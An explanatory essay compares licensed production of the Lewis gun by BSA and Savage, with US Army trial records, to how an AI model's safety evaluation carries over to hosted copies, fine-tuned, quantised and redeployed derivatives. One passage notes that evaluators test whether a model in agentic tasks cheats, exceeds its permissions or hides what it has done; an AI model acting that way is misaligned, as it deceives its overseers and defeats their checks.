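# Licensed production and inherited evaluation: the BSA and Savage Lewis guns and the derivatives of an evaluated AI model

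## What does it mean to license a design and to evaluate it?

The Lewis gun was a light machine gun of the First World War with a flat, round magazine on top. Isaac Lewis, a colonel in the US Army, developed it, and in 1914 the Birmingham Small Arms Company (BSA) bought a licence to make it in England. BSA made 145,397 during the war. According to American Rifleman's *The American Lewis Gun* (2021), the British contracted with a second firm, Savage Arms of Utica, New York, in 1915 to increase production. The two firms' guns looked alike and worked in the same way, but a soldier could not count on a part from one fitting the other.

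By 1916 the Lewis gun had a good reputation in the British army. That same year, American officers tested Lewis guns made by Savage and found them unreliable. In *Ordnance and the World War*, General William Crozier (1920), who as Chief of Ordnance ran the department that bought the US Army's weapons, asked why there were good Lewis guns in England while an American factory was producing poor ones. He declined to answer, adding only that no gun from the production for the British service had ever been available to the United States, even for a test.

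If nobody in Washington had fired a British service gun beside a Savage gun, nobody there could tell whether the British were praising the design or BSA's workmanship. Crozier was also not a neutral witness, since he was answering the charge that his department had kept a good weapon from American soldiers out of prejudice. American Rifleman, which takes Lewis's side, reports that the Savage guns did well on the Mexican border in 1916, while Crozier prints officers' reports that they did badly. But prejudice cannot explain everything. At a test in April 1916, Savage's own staff withdrew one of the company's two guns, saying it was still experimental.

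Whenever a new manufacturer makes an approved design, or anyone alters it, someone has to ask how much of the approval still holds. Developers of AI models, and companies that build on them, now face this question all the time. A developer tests a model for safety and publishes the results. A cloud company then runs the model on its own machines, a start-up trains it further on its own data, or a bank uses it on a customer-service page. Each of them would like to tell its customers that the model has passed its safety tests.

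### Making another firm's design

In licensed production, a firm manufactures a design after buying the right to do so from the design's owner. The license often comes with drawings, samples and advice, but the licensee has to find its own steel, machines and workers.

The design authority is the body that holds the master design and decides which changes to it are allowed. It may be the design's owner, the original manufacturer or the customer, and armies often keep the role for themselves. Without a design authority, two factories can each make small, sensible changes until their designs differ, and nobody can rule on which factory still has the real design.

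Parts are interchangeable when a part from one gun fits and works in another without hand fitting, in which a worker files or grinds a part until it fits one particular gun. A hand-fitted gun may work well, but a spare part may not fit it. To avoid this, factories set limits for each dimension and check every part, or a sample of parts, with gauges, which are tools that show whether a part is within those limits. The simplest gauge for a hole is a rod with one end the size of the smallest hole allowed and the other the size of the largest. The hole passes if the small end goes in and the large end does not.

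Interchangeability comes in degrees, and higher degrees take longer to achieve. Crozier prints testimony from J. E. Otterson, general manager of the Winchester arms company, about the British-designed Enfield rifle that American factories adapted for the US Army in 1917. The Ordnance Department wanted a high degree of interchangeability. Otterson said that this would cause delay and that, as a manufacturer, he did not consider it worthwhile, but he thought a military man should decide. The factory could tell the army how much delay a closer match between parts would cause, and the army, as design authority, had to decide whether it needed one.

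### Approving the design and checking the factory

The Lewis puzzle combines two judgements that engineers treat separately. Type approval is official acceptance of a design, based on tests of a sample. Conformity of production is proof that the articles a given factory makes match the approved design. For cars in the United Kingdom, for example, the Vehicle Certification Agency, part of the Department for Transport, oversees both.

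The Vehicle Certification Agency's *Type Approval for Automotive Systems and Components* describes type approval as confirmation that production samples of a design will meet specified performance standards. The agency records the product's specification and approves only that specification. For example, a manufacturer that wants approval for the brakes of a new family car submits documents describing them. The agency and the manufacturer then agree on a worst case to test, perhaps the heaviest version of the car, and the agency's engineers carry out the tests or watch them. If the brakes pass and the manufacturer later changes the pads, it has to inform the agency, but for a minor change a review of the documents may be enough, without more testing.

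Now suppose the car sells well and the manufacturer opens a second plant. The approved design is unchanged, but the first car off the new line may still have bad brakes. Conformity of production addresses this risk. According to the Vehicle Certification Agency's *What is CoP?*, the approval holder must keep a control plan, a document that sets out which checks the plant makes, how often, who makes them and what counts as a failure. The agency looks at whether the plan relates to the correct assembly site, how the approval holder controls changes the plant wants to make, and whether the paperwork is updated before a change goes into production. On-site visits take place at least every three years. The agency lists a new assembly plant that the existing clearance does not cover among the common problems that delay clearance.

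According to the Vehicle Certification Agency, the "manufacturer" on an approval must be able to prove that it can take responsibility for both design and manufacture, but it need not build the product itself. An independent importer is unlikely to qualify. A firm can therefore have its product built elsewhere and keep the approval, provided that it keeps control.

This distinction makes the puzzle of 1916 easier to solve. The British had officially adopted the Lewis in October 1915, in their own .303-inch calibre. When Savage made .303 guns for British and Canadian orders, it was supposed to be making the approved design, so a bad gun raised the question of whether the factory's output matched what the British had approved. The gun that Savage withdrew in April 1916 took the American cartridge. It was therefore an altered design, and even the strictest check on the factory could not have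 extended the British approval to it. A gun could jam because the factory had copied a good design poorly, or because the design was unfinished, even if the factory had copied it well.

### AI models and what people do to them

A large language model, the kind of AI model behind chatbots and coding assistants, takes in text and computes what should come next. What it computes depends on its weights, the numbers that make up the model, of which there may be hundreds of billions. They start out more or less random, and training adjusts them in small steps until the model does its task well. The developer then has the final weights as a set of files. Anyone who holds those files can copy them exactly, and can confirm the match by computing a short fingerprint of each copy (a checksum) and comparing the two. Gun-makers had no equivalent, because even two bolts made on the same machine on the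 same afternoon differ slightly, and a gauge shows only that the difference is small enough.

Some developers publish a model's weights for anyone to download. Others keep the weights private and let customers use the model over the internet, or supply it to chosen partners under contract.

Someone who has the weights can also change them. Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on a smaller set of data to change what it does. A law firm might fine-tune a model on its own contracts so that it drafts in the firm's style. Merging combines the weights of two or more models, for instance by averaging them. Either way, the result is a derivative, which is a model made by changing the weights of the original model that the developer evaluated.

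Quantisation means storing a model's weights at lower numerical precision so that the model costs less to run. A 16-bit weight can have any of 65,536 values, while a 4-bit weight can have only 16. Going from 16 bits to 4 shrinks a model with 70 billion weights from 140 gigabytes to about 35, and nearly every weight shifts slightly to the closest available value. The result is no longer an exact copy of the original, although it has had no new training.

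Companies can change a model's behaviour without changing its weights. A system prompt is standing instructions that a deployer gives a model before any user writes to it, such as an order to discuss only the company's own products. Filters block some requests before they reach the model and some answers before they reach the user. Tools let the model search the web, run code or send email. A deployment is the model as users meet it, with its host's software, system prompt, filters and tools. Two deployments of identical weights can therefore differ a great deal in what they will do for a user.

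### What a safety evaluation tests

A safety evaluation tests what harm one version of a model can or will do under stated conditions. Measuring what a model can do requires different tests from measuring what it will do.

Tests of dangerous capabilities measure what the model can do. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the nonprofit evaluator METR, compares the published safety policies of twelve developers, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The capabilities it identifies include help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, autonomous replication (the model copies itself and keeps itself running without human help) and automated AI research. Evaluators try to get the best performance they can out of the model in such tests, because a low score is reassuring only if they tried hard.

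To find out what a model will do, evaluators send it harmful requests, some disguised, and count how often it refuses. They also test how it behaves as an agent, using tools over many steps with little supervision. For this, they typically set up a mock workplace and watch whether the model stays on task and within its permissions, or cheats or hides what it has done.

All these results depend on the version of the weights, the system prompt, the tools, whether the filters were on, and how many attempts the evaluators allowed. If a developer finds that its chatbot refuses 99 per cent of harmful requests with the filters running, a company that downloads the bare weights learns little from that figure. The closest counterpart for cars is type approval, since both involve testing a sample and recording what it was. But type approval also freezes the car's specification and imposes a duty to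 report changes, which an evaluation report alone does not do.

### What "certified" can mean for an AI model

As of early December 2026, no authority in the United States or the European Union issues a general certificate that an AI model is safe. A company that calls a model "certified" or "safety-tested" is usually relying on something weaker.

The evaluation of an AI model is most often documented in the developer's own published report, which describes the tests and their results. Such reports can be long and candid, but the developer chose the tests and decided what counted as good enough. A review by outside evaluators is worth more, to the extent that they had real access to the model and were free to publish what they found.

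American developers have promised more outside scrutiny. In September 2026 six companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, signed a White House commitment built around independent audits and internal controls. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes the arrangement as self-regulation. The companies have since agreed to hire external safety auditors by 31 December and set January dates for control standards and board reviews, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) notes that the accord is nonbinding. An audit of a company's controls resembles the quality-system side of conformity of production more than it resembles a test of a design. It could show that a developer works carefully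 without showing how a particular model behaves on somebody else's servers.

Developers also have legal duties. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on the most advanced models, which the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes as covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, finds that state and international frameworks converge on safety plans, public disclosure, risk assessment and risk mitigation. In the European Union, the rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, with enforcement to follow a year later. Developers may show compliance by following a code of practice or, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) notes, in other ways. Meeting all these duties does not give a developer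 a certificate that it could pass on with the weights.

The United States may be moving towards something closer to type approval. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) describe three proposals before Congress that would each set up a regulator with power to block dangerous models. One of them, the MONITOR Act, would require approval before the release of an advanced model, which they say would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. If they are right, the largest American developers already need something like the government's consent to launch. But that consent is given for one developer's model at one moment, so a host or partner that later changes the model cannot simply assume that the consent covers the changed version.

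### Four ways to depart from the evaluated model

One of those three proposals, the Office of Rep. Trahan's *The Frontier Act* (2026), offers a useful definition of "deploy". Its July text, since revised, defines the term as making a model available to a third party "for use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". Those activities change different things about the model, so it helps to separate four cases, although one product can involve several of them (a partner might fine-tune a model, quantise the result and run it on its own servers).

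The simplest case is an exact copy on another host. The copy's weights are identical to the original's, bit for bit, so a direct comparison can establish whether the two match. But the host's hardware, software, filters and default system prompt may differ from those used in the evaluation. A host that quantises the weights is no longer running an exact copy, even if it sells the model under the same name.

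A fine-tuned derivative is a model whose weights somebody has deliberately changed. It most closely resembles the Lewis gun that Savage adapted to the American cartridge. Most of the design carried over, but the gun tested was not the one the British had adopted.

A partner's product may leave the model's weights unchanged but change nearly everything around them, including the system prompt, the tools, the filters and the users. Vehicle regulators deal with a similar situation. The Vehicle Certification Agency's glossary defines a "completed vehicle" as one built in more than one stage, normally by two or more manufacturers, and gives the example of a concrete mixer on a cab chassis. Even if the chassis is excellent, someone still has to check that the finished vehicle can stop when it is carrying wet concrete.

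Finally, the same developer may release a new version. It usually has new weights and often keeps most of the old name, and customers may not think to ask about the change because the design authority made it. An old verdict can be too favorable or too harsh for the new version. Crozier records that the Lewis gun for American ammunition had gone through more than fifteen important changes by the spring of 1917, and in May of that year a War Department board called it a first-class machine gun.

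## Why did the BSA and Savage Lewis guns differ?

BSA and Savage obtained their rights by separate routes, and nobody seems to have controlled both firms' guns. Savage began production with two BSA guns as models, used its own steel and workers, and later adapted the gun to the American army's cartridge. The change of cartridge, usually the only cause that short histories mention, accounts for the largest differences but not all of them, because Savage also made guns for the British cartridge.

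### Two licences from one patent

The Lewis gun began as a design by Samuel McClean, an American inventor whose patents passed to the Automatic Arms Company of Buffalo, New York. McClean's gun was too heavy and complicated to be useful, according to Small Arms Defense Journal, and in 1910 the company asked Lewis to rework it. Automatic Arms held the patents but never manufactured a Lewis gun, leaving that to others.

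In testimony that Crozier prints, Lewis told a Senate committee in December 1917 that a group of Belgian bankers bought the European rights in the autumn of 1912. The head of the group had watched a single gun fire at a target from an aeroplane. Gun Mart's *BSA Light Infantry Pattern Lewis Machine Gun* describes the rights as covering Europe and the whole eastern hemisphere. The Belgian company, Armes Automatiques Lewis, planned to have several local firms make the parts and to assemble them in a central factory. It had trouble with the barrels, so Lewis went to England and asked BSA to make 100. BSA inspected the gun, liked it and applied for the sole right to manufacture it.

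Small Arms Defense Journal dates BSA's licence to late 1913, while American Rifleman's *I Have This Old Gun* gives 1914. Lewis testified that BSA spent eighteen months preparing before it first delivered "interchangeable guns" to the British government in November 1914. If he remembered correctly, BSA started work before either licence date. BSA's guns also carried the Belgian company's name. One is marked as made by BSA "for Armes Automatiques Lewis Belgium", according to Ingenium's *Gun, machine*, a catalogue entry from Canada's national science museums.

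Savage's licence is harder to trace, and no copy of it seems to be in print. Papers Past's *The Lewis Gun*, a New Zealand newspaper report of the Senate hearing, describes Savage as holding the exclusive American right to make the gun. Automatic Arms is the obvious licensor, because the Belgian company's rights did not extend to America. The royalties Savage paid on its guns also support this. Lewis testified that he was entitled to 43 per cent of them and Automatic Arms to the other 57. In 1916 he received $10,889 on 353 guns and their spare parts, or about $31 a gun.

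Several histories confuse a licence to make a gun with an order for guns. According to Small Arms Defense Journal, BSA contracted with Savage because BSA could not keep up with demand. American Rifleman reports that Britain placed the contract. But in May 1916 a member of Parliament asked why the government had given Savage an order worth about £1.4 million when a Midlands firm had offered to do the work for roughly two-thirds of the price. David Lloyd George, then Minister of Munitions, replied that the order was "not on British account" and that the British firm already had orders for its total output over an extended period, according to Hansard's *HC Deb 10 May 1916 vol 82 c682W* (1916).

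Neither man named the weapon, but the Lewis gun fits. The buyer may have been Canada or Russia, both of which ordered Lewis guns from Savage. In December 1915 Savage's vice-president, W. G. Greene, told the US Ordnance Department that the company could not spare even one gun, because its deliveries to the Department of Militia and Defence in Ottawa were just coming due. Canada had good reason to buy from an American factory, since a press report of July 1915, reproduced in RMR Museum's *Lewis Machine Gun*, described the Birmingham makers as "working night and day on British orders". Lloyd George's answer does not rule out some other British order, but it casts some doubt on the story that Savage started out as BSA's subcontractor.

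Some Canadians knew that the BSA and Savage guns were different. Ontario Scrapbook Hansard (1917) reports a speech in which Newton Rowell, leader of the opposition in the Ontario legislature, complained that people were confusing the two. The province had paid for Savage guns. When Rowell visited the army camp at Shorncliffe, in England, the guns in use were BSA guns, and he asked where the Canadian ones were.

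Only Automatic Arms and Lewis himself were connected to both BSA's and Savage's rights to the gun. There is no sign that Automatic Arms kept a master set of drawings or ruled on changes. Lewis was better placed to act as design authority, since he knew both firms and had a financial interest in the gun's success. But he was in Europe while Savage was working on its American version, and he said of the US Army's 1916 tests of that version, "I did not even know of them." He also told the senators in December 1917 that the design was the same as in 1913, "no better and no worse", although Savage had by then reworked the gun for American ammunition. If Lewis meant what he said, he cannot have been approving the changes.

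Each army judged the gun it was buying. Britain had approved the .303 gun that BSA made in Birmingham, and boards of American officers evaluated the guns Savage submitted. Nobody was responsible for checking whether a bolt from Savage's factory in Utica would work in a BSA gun.

### How many guns BSA made

Sources disagree about whether BSA's large production total is for the First World War or the Second. American Rifleman and Small Arms Defense Journal both give 145,397 guns for the First. *Lewis machine gun .303*, from the Historical Breechloading Smallarms Association (HBSA), gives 50,000 for the First and 150,050 for the Second, although these figures do not add up to its stated total of 202,050. Osprey Publishing's *The Strange Early History of American Machine Guns Part II* also puts combined British and American production at only 50,000 by the end of the First World War.

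The larger number is for the First World War. Lewis testified in December 1917 that BSA was making 1,600 guns a week. At that rate, it would have made more than 70,000 in the eleven months before the armistice. A BSA gun that Ingenium dates to 1914–18 is numbered 71801, so if BSA numbered its guns in sequence, it passed 50,000 during the war. Britain also had little reason to order another 150,000 for the Second World War, because it had begun replacing the Lewis with the Bren gun in 1935.

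The figure of 50,000 may have begun as a count of guns in use. According to Papers Past's report, Lewis told the senators that 50,000 were on the front in a recent British offensive. That may be too high, since Western Front Association's *BSA* (2008) reports that just over 30,000 BSA guns had been supplied to the British force in France by the armistice. Neither figure is a production total, because BSA also had to equip aircraft, supply allies and training camps, and replace losses.

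### How the gun works

A Lewis gun fires eight to ten shots a second while the gunner holds the trigger, and empties its usual 47-cartridge magazine in about five seconds. For this to work, some parts have to fit the cartridge closely, while others never touch it.

The bolt is the steel block that pushes each cartridge into the barrel and closes the barrel behind it. It rides on a post that stands up from the piston, a long rod below the barrel. Teeth along the piston's underside turn a toothed wheel with a coiled spring inside it, like the mainspring of a clock. Before the first shot, the gunner pulls a handle to draw the piston and bolt to the rear, which winds the spring, and a catch holds them there.

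When the gunner presses the trigger, the catch releases the rod and the spring drives it forward. The bolt pushes a cartridge into the chamber, the widened rear end of the barrel, and stops. The post keeps moving along a curved slot in the bolt, turning the bolt so that its lugs swing into recesses in the body of the gun and lock it in place. At the end of its travel, the post drives the firing pin into the base of the cartridge, and the gun fires.

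Gas from the burning powder pushes the bullet along the barrel. Some of the gas escapes through a small hole in the barrel into a cylinder below and blows the piston back. The post slides back along the curved slot, unlocks the bolt and carries it to the rear. Hooks on the bolt, called extractors, pull out the empty cartridge case by its base, and an ejector knocks it clear of the gun. Meanwhile the teeth on the rod wind the spring for the next shot.

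The same backward stroke brings up a new cartridge. The flat magazine, known as a pan, holds the cartridges in two layers with their noses towards the centre. As the bolt travels back, a stud on it swings a feed arm sideways. A small catch on the arm, the feed pawl, pushes the pan round by one place, clockwise according to Naval History and Heritage Command's *Lewis Machine Gun*. Other pawls stop the pan from turning too far or springing back. The arm and a cartridge guide then put the next cartridge where the bolt can collect it on its way forward. The pan has no spring to push the cartridges along, so the bolt's movement has to advance them.

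The gun therefore needs the bolt to move at about the right speed. If the gas pushes too weakly, the bolt may not travel far enough to turn the pan, and if it pushes too hard, the parts batter one another. The gunner can adjust the flow of gas with a regulator at the front of the cylinder.

An aluminium radiator surrounds the barrel inside a wide tube, and the muzzle blast draws cooling air through the tube. This cooling system is the gun's most recognisable feature, but neither part touches a cartridge.

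### What the American cartridge changed

The British army used the .303 cartridge and the American army used the .30-06, a .30-inch cartridge adopted in 1906. Their bullets are almost equally wide, so the names make the cartridges seem more alike than they are.

The British case is rimmed, with a flange about 13.7 millimetres across at its base for the extractors to catch on. The American case is rimless, with a base only about 12 millimetres across and a groove cut around it instead. The American cartridge is also more powerful and about 7 millimetres longer.

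Savage had to change most of the parts that handle the cartridge. The pan and feed mechanism had to take longer cartridges with narrower bases. The front of the bolt had to fit a different base, and the extractors had to reach into a groove instead of hooking over a flange. The barrel needed a new chamber and a slightly narrower bore. Savage also had to alter the gas system, since the stronger cartridge would otherwise have driven the piston back too hard.

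American Rifleman attributes the differences between the Model 1917, Savage's gun for the American cartridge, and the British gun to "minor dimensional variances" and different types of bipod. That fairly describes how the two guns look, but the differences mattered for repairs, because an armourer could not use extractors made for the .303 gun to fix a .30-06 one.

The gun that Savage withdrew in April 1916 had trouble with these same parts, and it fed badly and ruptured cartridges. Crozier does not give the mechanical cause, but an unfinished change of cartridge could plausibly explain both faults.

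Lewis's 1911 prototype fired the American cartridge, according to American Rifleman. He took his four prototypes to Europe in 1913, and the gun he developed with BSA was built around the .303. Savage used BSA's gun as its model, so it had to convert the design back to the American cartridge. BSA had found the same conversion difficult. Lewis testified that BSA hurriedly adapted its first two guns to American ammunition for a US test in 1913, and that parts broke because the firm had not tempered the metal properly. The failure may therefore have been due as much to poor tempering as to the change of cartridge.

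Some changes of calibre were much easier. The Netherlands used a Lewis gun for its own 6.5-millimetre cartridge, whose bullet is much narrower than the .303's. Because the Dutch case is also rimmed and its base is nearly the same size as the British one, the bolt, extractors and feed could stay much as they were, and the barrel was the main part that had to change. The American bullet was far closer in width to the British one, but its case required more new parts.

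### What Savage could learn from two guns

None of this explains why Savage's .303 guns differed from BSA's, since both fired the same cartridge and were supposed to follow the same design. The differences probably arose partly from how the design crossed the Atlantic.

In September 1915, as Savage was starting production, the Ordnance Department asked it for a gun to test. Greene replied that the company had only two and needed both in the factory, one as "a manufacturing model" and the other as an experimental model. BSA had made both guns.

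A finished gun shows the shape of each part but gives little indication of how much the part's size may vary. Suppose BSA makes a pin between 9.95 and 10.00 millimetres wide, to go into a hole between 10.02 and 10.05. In the gun that Savage receives, the pin measures 9.95 and the hole 10.02. Savage cannot know that both are at the bottom of BSA's ranges. It uses the two measurements as its targets and allows 0.03 millimetres either way, so its pins run from 9.92 to 9.98 and its holes from 9.99 to 10.05. Each company's pins fit all of its own holes, but BSA's largest pin, at 10.00, will not go into Savage's smallest hole, at 9.99.

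These measurements are invented, but any factory that works from a sample faces this problem, and a Lewis gun has about a hundred parts. Each factory can make parts that are interchangeable among its own guns but don't fit the other factory's.

Savage may have had drawings as well. Greene's letter mentions only the guns, and there is no evidence whether BSA sent gauges. If BSA did not, Savage had to make its own, and small differences between the two sets could have caused misfits even if both firms used identical drawings.

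BSA had much more help when it was learning to make the gun. According to Gun Mart, it put its experimental department at Lewis's disposal, so the inventor was there to answer questions. The Western Front Association says that many of Lewis's skilled workers fled the German invasion of Belgium in 1914 and went to work at BSA. By contrast, Greene wrote that his company had two guns to work from, and Savage had guns due for delivery to Canada only about three months later.

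### Steel and workmanship

The best evidence about Savage's manufacturing comes from the 353 guns the US Army bought in the summer of 1916 for use on the Mexican border. Savage had made them for Canada, and they fired British ammunition, so the change of cartridge cannot have caused their faults.

The army's School of Musketry received thirteen of these guns new. In its January 1917 report, which Crozier reprints, the school stated that several parts did not fit properly when the guns arrived. The worst trouble was at the joints between the barrel groups and the receivers (the main bodies of the guns). The school blamed most of the other misfits on poor workmanship and lack of finish. If the parts of a new Savage gun did not fit one another, they were unlikely to all fit a BSA gun.

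A group of soldiers at El Paso had reached a similar view a month earlier. The group included an efficiency engineer at the carmaker Studebaker and the assistant chief engineer at Chevrolet. They complained of poor steel in the feed pawls and of a gas cylinder full of pits and imperfections. They estimated that Savage could make the gun for $50 or $55 in labour and materials, and noted that the government was paying $1,000.

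They also blamed bad heat treatment, the heating and cooling that makes steel hard or tough. They wrote that the ejector often bent and nearly always became battered within 80 to 150 shots. A factory's gauges can fail to detect this kind of fault, because a soft ejector may be the right size when it leaves the factory but deform by the end of its third magazine.

But the soldiers were comparing the Savage gun with the Benét-Mercié, the light machine gun that the US Army already had, not with a Lewis gun from BSA. They objected to the thin sheet steel of the magazine, but they could not tell whether Savage had used thinner steel than BSA. The badly fitting parts are better evidence against Savage than the flimsy magazine is, because no sensible designer would specify a barrel that fits its receiver badly.

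### Did the differences disappear?

According to a common account, credited to the arms historian Ian Skennerton, BSA and Savage guns were not completely interchangeable in the First World War, but the problem had been "rectified" by the Second. This cannot be true of every part, because Savage guns made for the American cartridge reached Britain during the Second World War, and these needed different barrels, bolts and magazines from the .303 guns. In 1940 Britain issued separate instructions for them under the name .300, to distinguish them from the .303.

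The claim could be true of the .303 guns alone. Armourers had two decades to refit Savage's guns or replace their worst parts with British ones. It could also be true of parts such as the butt, which don't touch the cartridge. It is hard to say more without knowing which guns and parts the claim covers.

A list of which BSA and Savage parts fitted both guns would settle the matter, but nobody seems to have published one. Savage issued its own handbooks, including Savage Arms Company's *Savage-Lewis automatic machine gun, air-cooled gas-operated, model 1915* (1915) and Savage Arms Corporation's *Hand-book of the Lewis machine gun, model 1917, caliber .30* (1917). A handbook for one maker's gun can help an armourer maintain it, but does not establish that another maker's spares will fit.

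The magazine, feed mechanism, bolt, extractors, barrel and gas system could not simply be swapped between a British .303 gun and an American .30-06 gun. If parts were swapped between .303 guns from the two factories, the joint between barrel and receiver would be the most likely place for trouble, given what the School of Musketry found. The rest is guesswork, but guns from both factories survive, and an armourer could quickly settle much of it by comparing one of each.

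## Did the British gun's record hold for the American-made gun?

Even if no part of a Savage gun had fitted a BSA gun, the Savage gun might still have fired as reliably. Many Americans assumed it did. In January 1918 Senator George Chamberlain, who chaired the Senate's Committee on Military Affairs, complained that the army had dithered over machine guns while an American factory was making the Lewis for Britain. He said the British had 70,000 Lewis guns at the front, and every British soldier whose testimony he had seen praised them. Crozier objected that listeners might think these guns were American-made, when BSA had made the great majority of them.

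The American army had by then tried Lewis guns from both factories:

| Trial | Maker and cartridge | State of the gun | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 1913, Springfield Armory | BSA, .30-06 | Hurried conversion of an early gun | 206 stoppages, 35 broken parts |
| April 1916, Springfield Armory | Savage, .30-06 | Experimental | Savage withdrew it |
| April 1916, Springfield Armory | Savage, .303 | British pattern | 314 stoppages, 8 broken parts in 15,000 rounds |
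| June 1916, Plattsburg | Savage, .303 | British pattern | Excellent, in fewer than 2,000 rounds |
| School of Musketry, report of January 1917 | Savage, .303 | 13 new guns from a Canadian order | Undependable after 166,180 rounds in all |
| April and May 1917, navy and army tests | Savage, .30-06 | More than fifteen important changes | Passed |

### Two trials at Springfield

In September 1913 five officers compared seven machine guns at the government's armory in Springfield, Massachusetts, to find out whether any was clearly better than the army's Benét-Mercié. The Lewis gun's main rivals were the Benét-Mercié and the Vickers, a heavier, water-cooled gun. In the endurance test the Benét-Mercié stopped 59 times and broke seven parts, the Vickers stopped 23 times and broke none, and the Lewis did far worse than either. The officers decided that the Lewis was not clearly better than the Benét-Mercié.

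This gun came from BSA, so the maker's name alone did not guarantee a satisfactory gun. Lewis blamed its faults on haste and badly tempered metal, and admitted to the senators in 1917 that he could not call the gun satisfactory as it stood in 1913. Crozier, who otherwise agreed with Lewis about little, thought Lewis might well be right about the cause, and wrote that the Ordnance Department had never found fault with the design's principles.

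Another, more specific explanation is how far the Lewis gun's piston travels before it starts to unlock the bolt. This free travel gives the pressure in the barrel time to fall. In *The Machine Gun*, his history for the US Navy, Chinn (1951) puts it at 0.875 inch in the earliest guns and 1.0625 inch in later ones. With the shorter travel, the bolt began to open while the pressure was still too high. Cartridge cases stuck or burst, and the bolt flew back hard enough to break other parts. Chinn thinks BSA's engineers may have lengthened the travel without Lewis knowing.

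A difference of three-sixteenths of an inch could explain the broken parts of 1913 if BSA's two test guns still had the shorter travel. However, Chinn writes that Lewis left for Europe after the 1913 trial, but Lewis left in January and the trial took place in September. Chinn's explanation also fits 1916 poorly, because he writes that Savage's guns had the longer travel.

In April 1916 Savage brought two guns to Springfield. After it withdrew the .30-06 gun, the board went on with the .303, which fired 15,000 rounds and stopped 314 times. That is an average of one stoppage every 48 rounds, or roughly one per 47-round magazine. (Some magazines probably ran through cleanly and others jammed several times, since stoppages need not have been evenly spread.)

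The board compared this result with the Benét-Mercié's 59 stoppages, or one every 254 rounds, but it took that figure from the 1913 trial and had not fired the two guns side by side. Only one officer had sat on both boards. If BSA's Lewis also fired 15,000 rounds in the 1913 endurance test, as the comparison implies, it stopped about once every 73 rounds. Savage's gun broke far fewer parts than BSA's but stopped more often, even though it fired the cartridge for which Britain had adopted the design.

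The board noted that the Lewis was lighter and simpler than its rivals, called its future reliability an open question, and recommended another test if Savage developed a satisfactory .30-06 version. In July the same officers tested a Colt machine gun and preferred it to the .303 Lewis for general use. But they preferred the Lewis for aeroplanes because it was lighter and carried its own magazine, even though it was more likely to malfunction.

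### Why a short test could mislead

In June 1916 General Leonard Wood, who commanded the army's Eastern Department and admired the Lewis, had some of his own officers compare Savage's .303 Lewis with a Benét-Mercié at Plattsburg, New York. They reported that the Lewis performed excellently and the Benét-Mercié very badly.

Crozier objected that the testers had fired fewer than 2,000 rounds from the Lewis, and said a proper test required at least 20,000. He also complained that ordinary soldiers had looked after the Benét-Mercié, a gun that often failed in unskilled hands. The army's Inspector General thought the second complaint was fair and called the whole test unauthorized and improper.

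The guns became less reliable as they fired more rounds. The School of Musketry fired an average of about 12,800 rounds from each of its 13 border guns. At first it had very little trouble beyond what it attributed to inexperienced gunners or bad ammunition. After about 2,000 rounds per gun, a different kind of jam began, caused by worn feed arms, bent cartridge guides and failed magazines. The magazines caused about half of these jams. By the end, the school did not trust the guns to fire a single magazine without a malfunction.

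If the Plattsburg gun was like these, Wood's officers stopped firing just before the trouble usually started. The army could have received an accurate report from them and still learned little about how the gun would behave after a few weeks of hard use.

The school listed 293 parts as broken, worn or lost. That total makes the guns look worse than they were, because the school had lost 162 of the parts and another 13 were broken cleaning rods. The rest were 44 broken gun parts, or about one for every 3,800 rounds, and 74 worn ones, 57 of them magazines. The school listed the losses without blaming the design for them, although WeaponsMan, a blog by a former Special Forces weapons specialist, complains that it blamed the design for losses as well as breakages.

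The magazines were the weakest point, and a magazine is easy to replace. The school wanted to test the guns with good magazines and new feed parts, but it had no spares. It rejected the Lewis "in its present state of development" but predicted that a dependable version would make an excellent front-line gun.

### Did the guns do well in Mexico?

American Rifleman reports that the Savage guns did well in Mexico but does not name a unit or a test to support this. In one of the unfavorable reports that Crozier prints, soldiers at El Paso complained of poor steel and also gave numbers.

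They described firing two Benét-Merciés and four Lewis guns for ninety seconds. The Benét-Merciés fired 348 and 364 rounds, with three jams between them. The best Lewis fired 117 rounds, and the worst fired nine before a jam put it out of action. The Lewis guns were a few months old, while the Benét-Merciés had been in use for about six years. Experts from Savage had also trained the soldiers, so unfamiliarity with the gun is a weak explanation for the Lewis results.

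The El Paso letter has weaknesses as evidence. Its writers had met Crozier when he came to watch machine-gun instruction, and they sent it to him to use as he saw fit. It also gives two different counts of the best Lewis gun's jams, four in one sentence and two in another. But its writers were not the only ones to question the Lewis. In March 1917 General John Pershing forwarded reports from two infantry regiments and wrote that extensive tests had failed to show that the Lewis was better than the Benét-Mercié for infantry and cavalry. Pershing then commanded the army's Southern Department and would soon lead the American forces in France.

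Pershing was answering a question the army kept asking, whether the Lewis was enough of an improvement to justify replacing the gun the army already had. He did not call the Lewis a bad gun, and a weapon that failed that test could still be useful to an army that, like Britain's, needed every machine gun it could get.

Lewis dismissed arsenal trials and said that war was the only real test of a weapon. That is a reasonable objection to the Springfield results, but it does not discredit the results of months of firing by soldiers in Texas. The favorable reports may still be true. The School of Musketry's guns also gave little trouble at first, and a soldier who fired only a few magazines could honestly have said that his Lewis worked well.

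### Good guns in England

Crozier asked "why good Lewis guns were in England" when American ones were poor. The question is hard to answer because the American army had never tested a British service gun, only BSA's hurried conversion of 1913.

The best comparison is between the two firms' .303 guns, though even that is imperfect. The British record consisted mostly of orders, battlefield use and praise. By 1916 the British army had begun to give Lewis guns to platoons, according to 1914-1918-online, an encyclopedia of the war. In February 1917 the British journalist Sidney Brooks, whom Chinn quotes, called the Lewis by far the most popular and effective machine gun in the Allied armies, though he said he was speaking as a layman. None of this provides a stoppage rate to compare with Savage's.

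BSA's guns may have jammed quite often too. Segel, writing in Small Arms Review, notes that nothing else on the battlefield was like the Lewis. A soldier who needs a machine gun he can carry forward may forgive a jam he can clear in a few seconds. The American boards counted every jam and compared the Lewis with the Vickers, a gun for holding a position.

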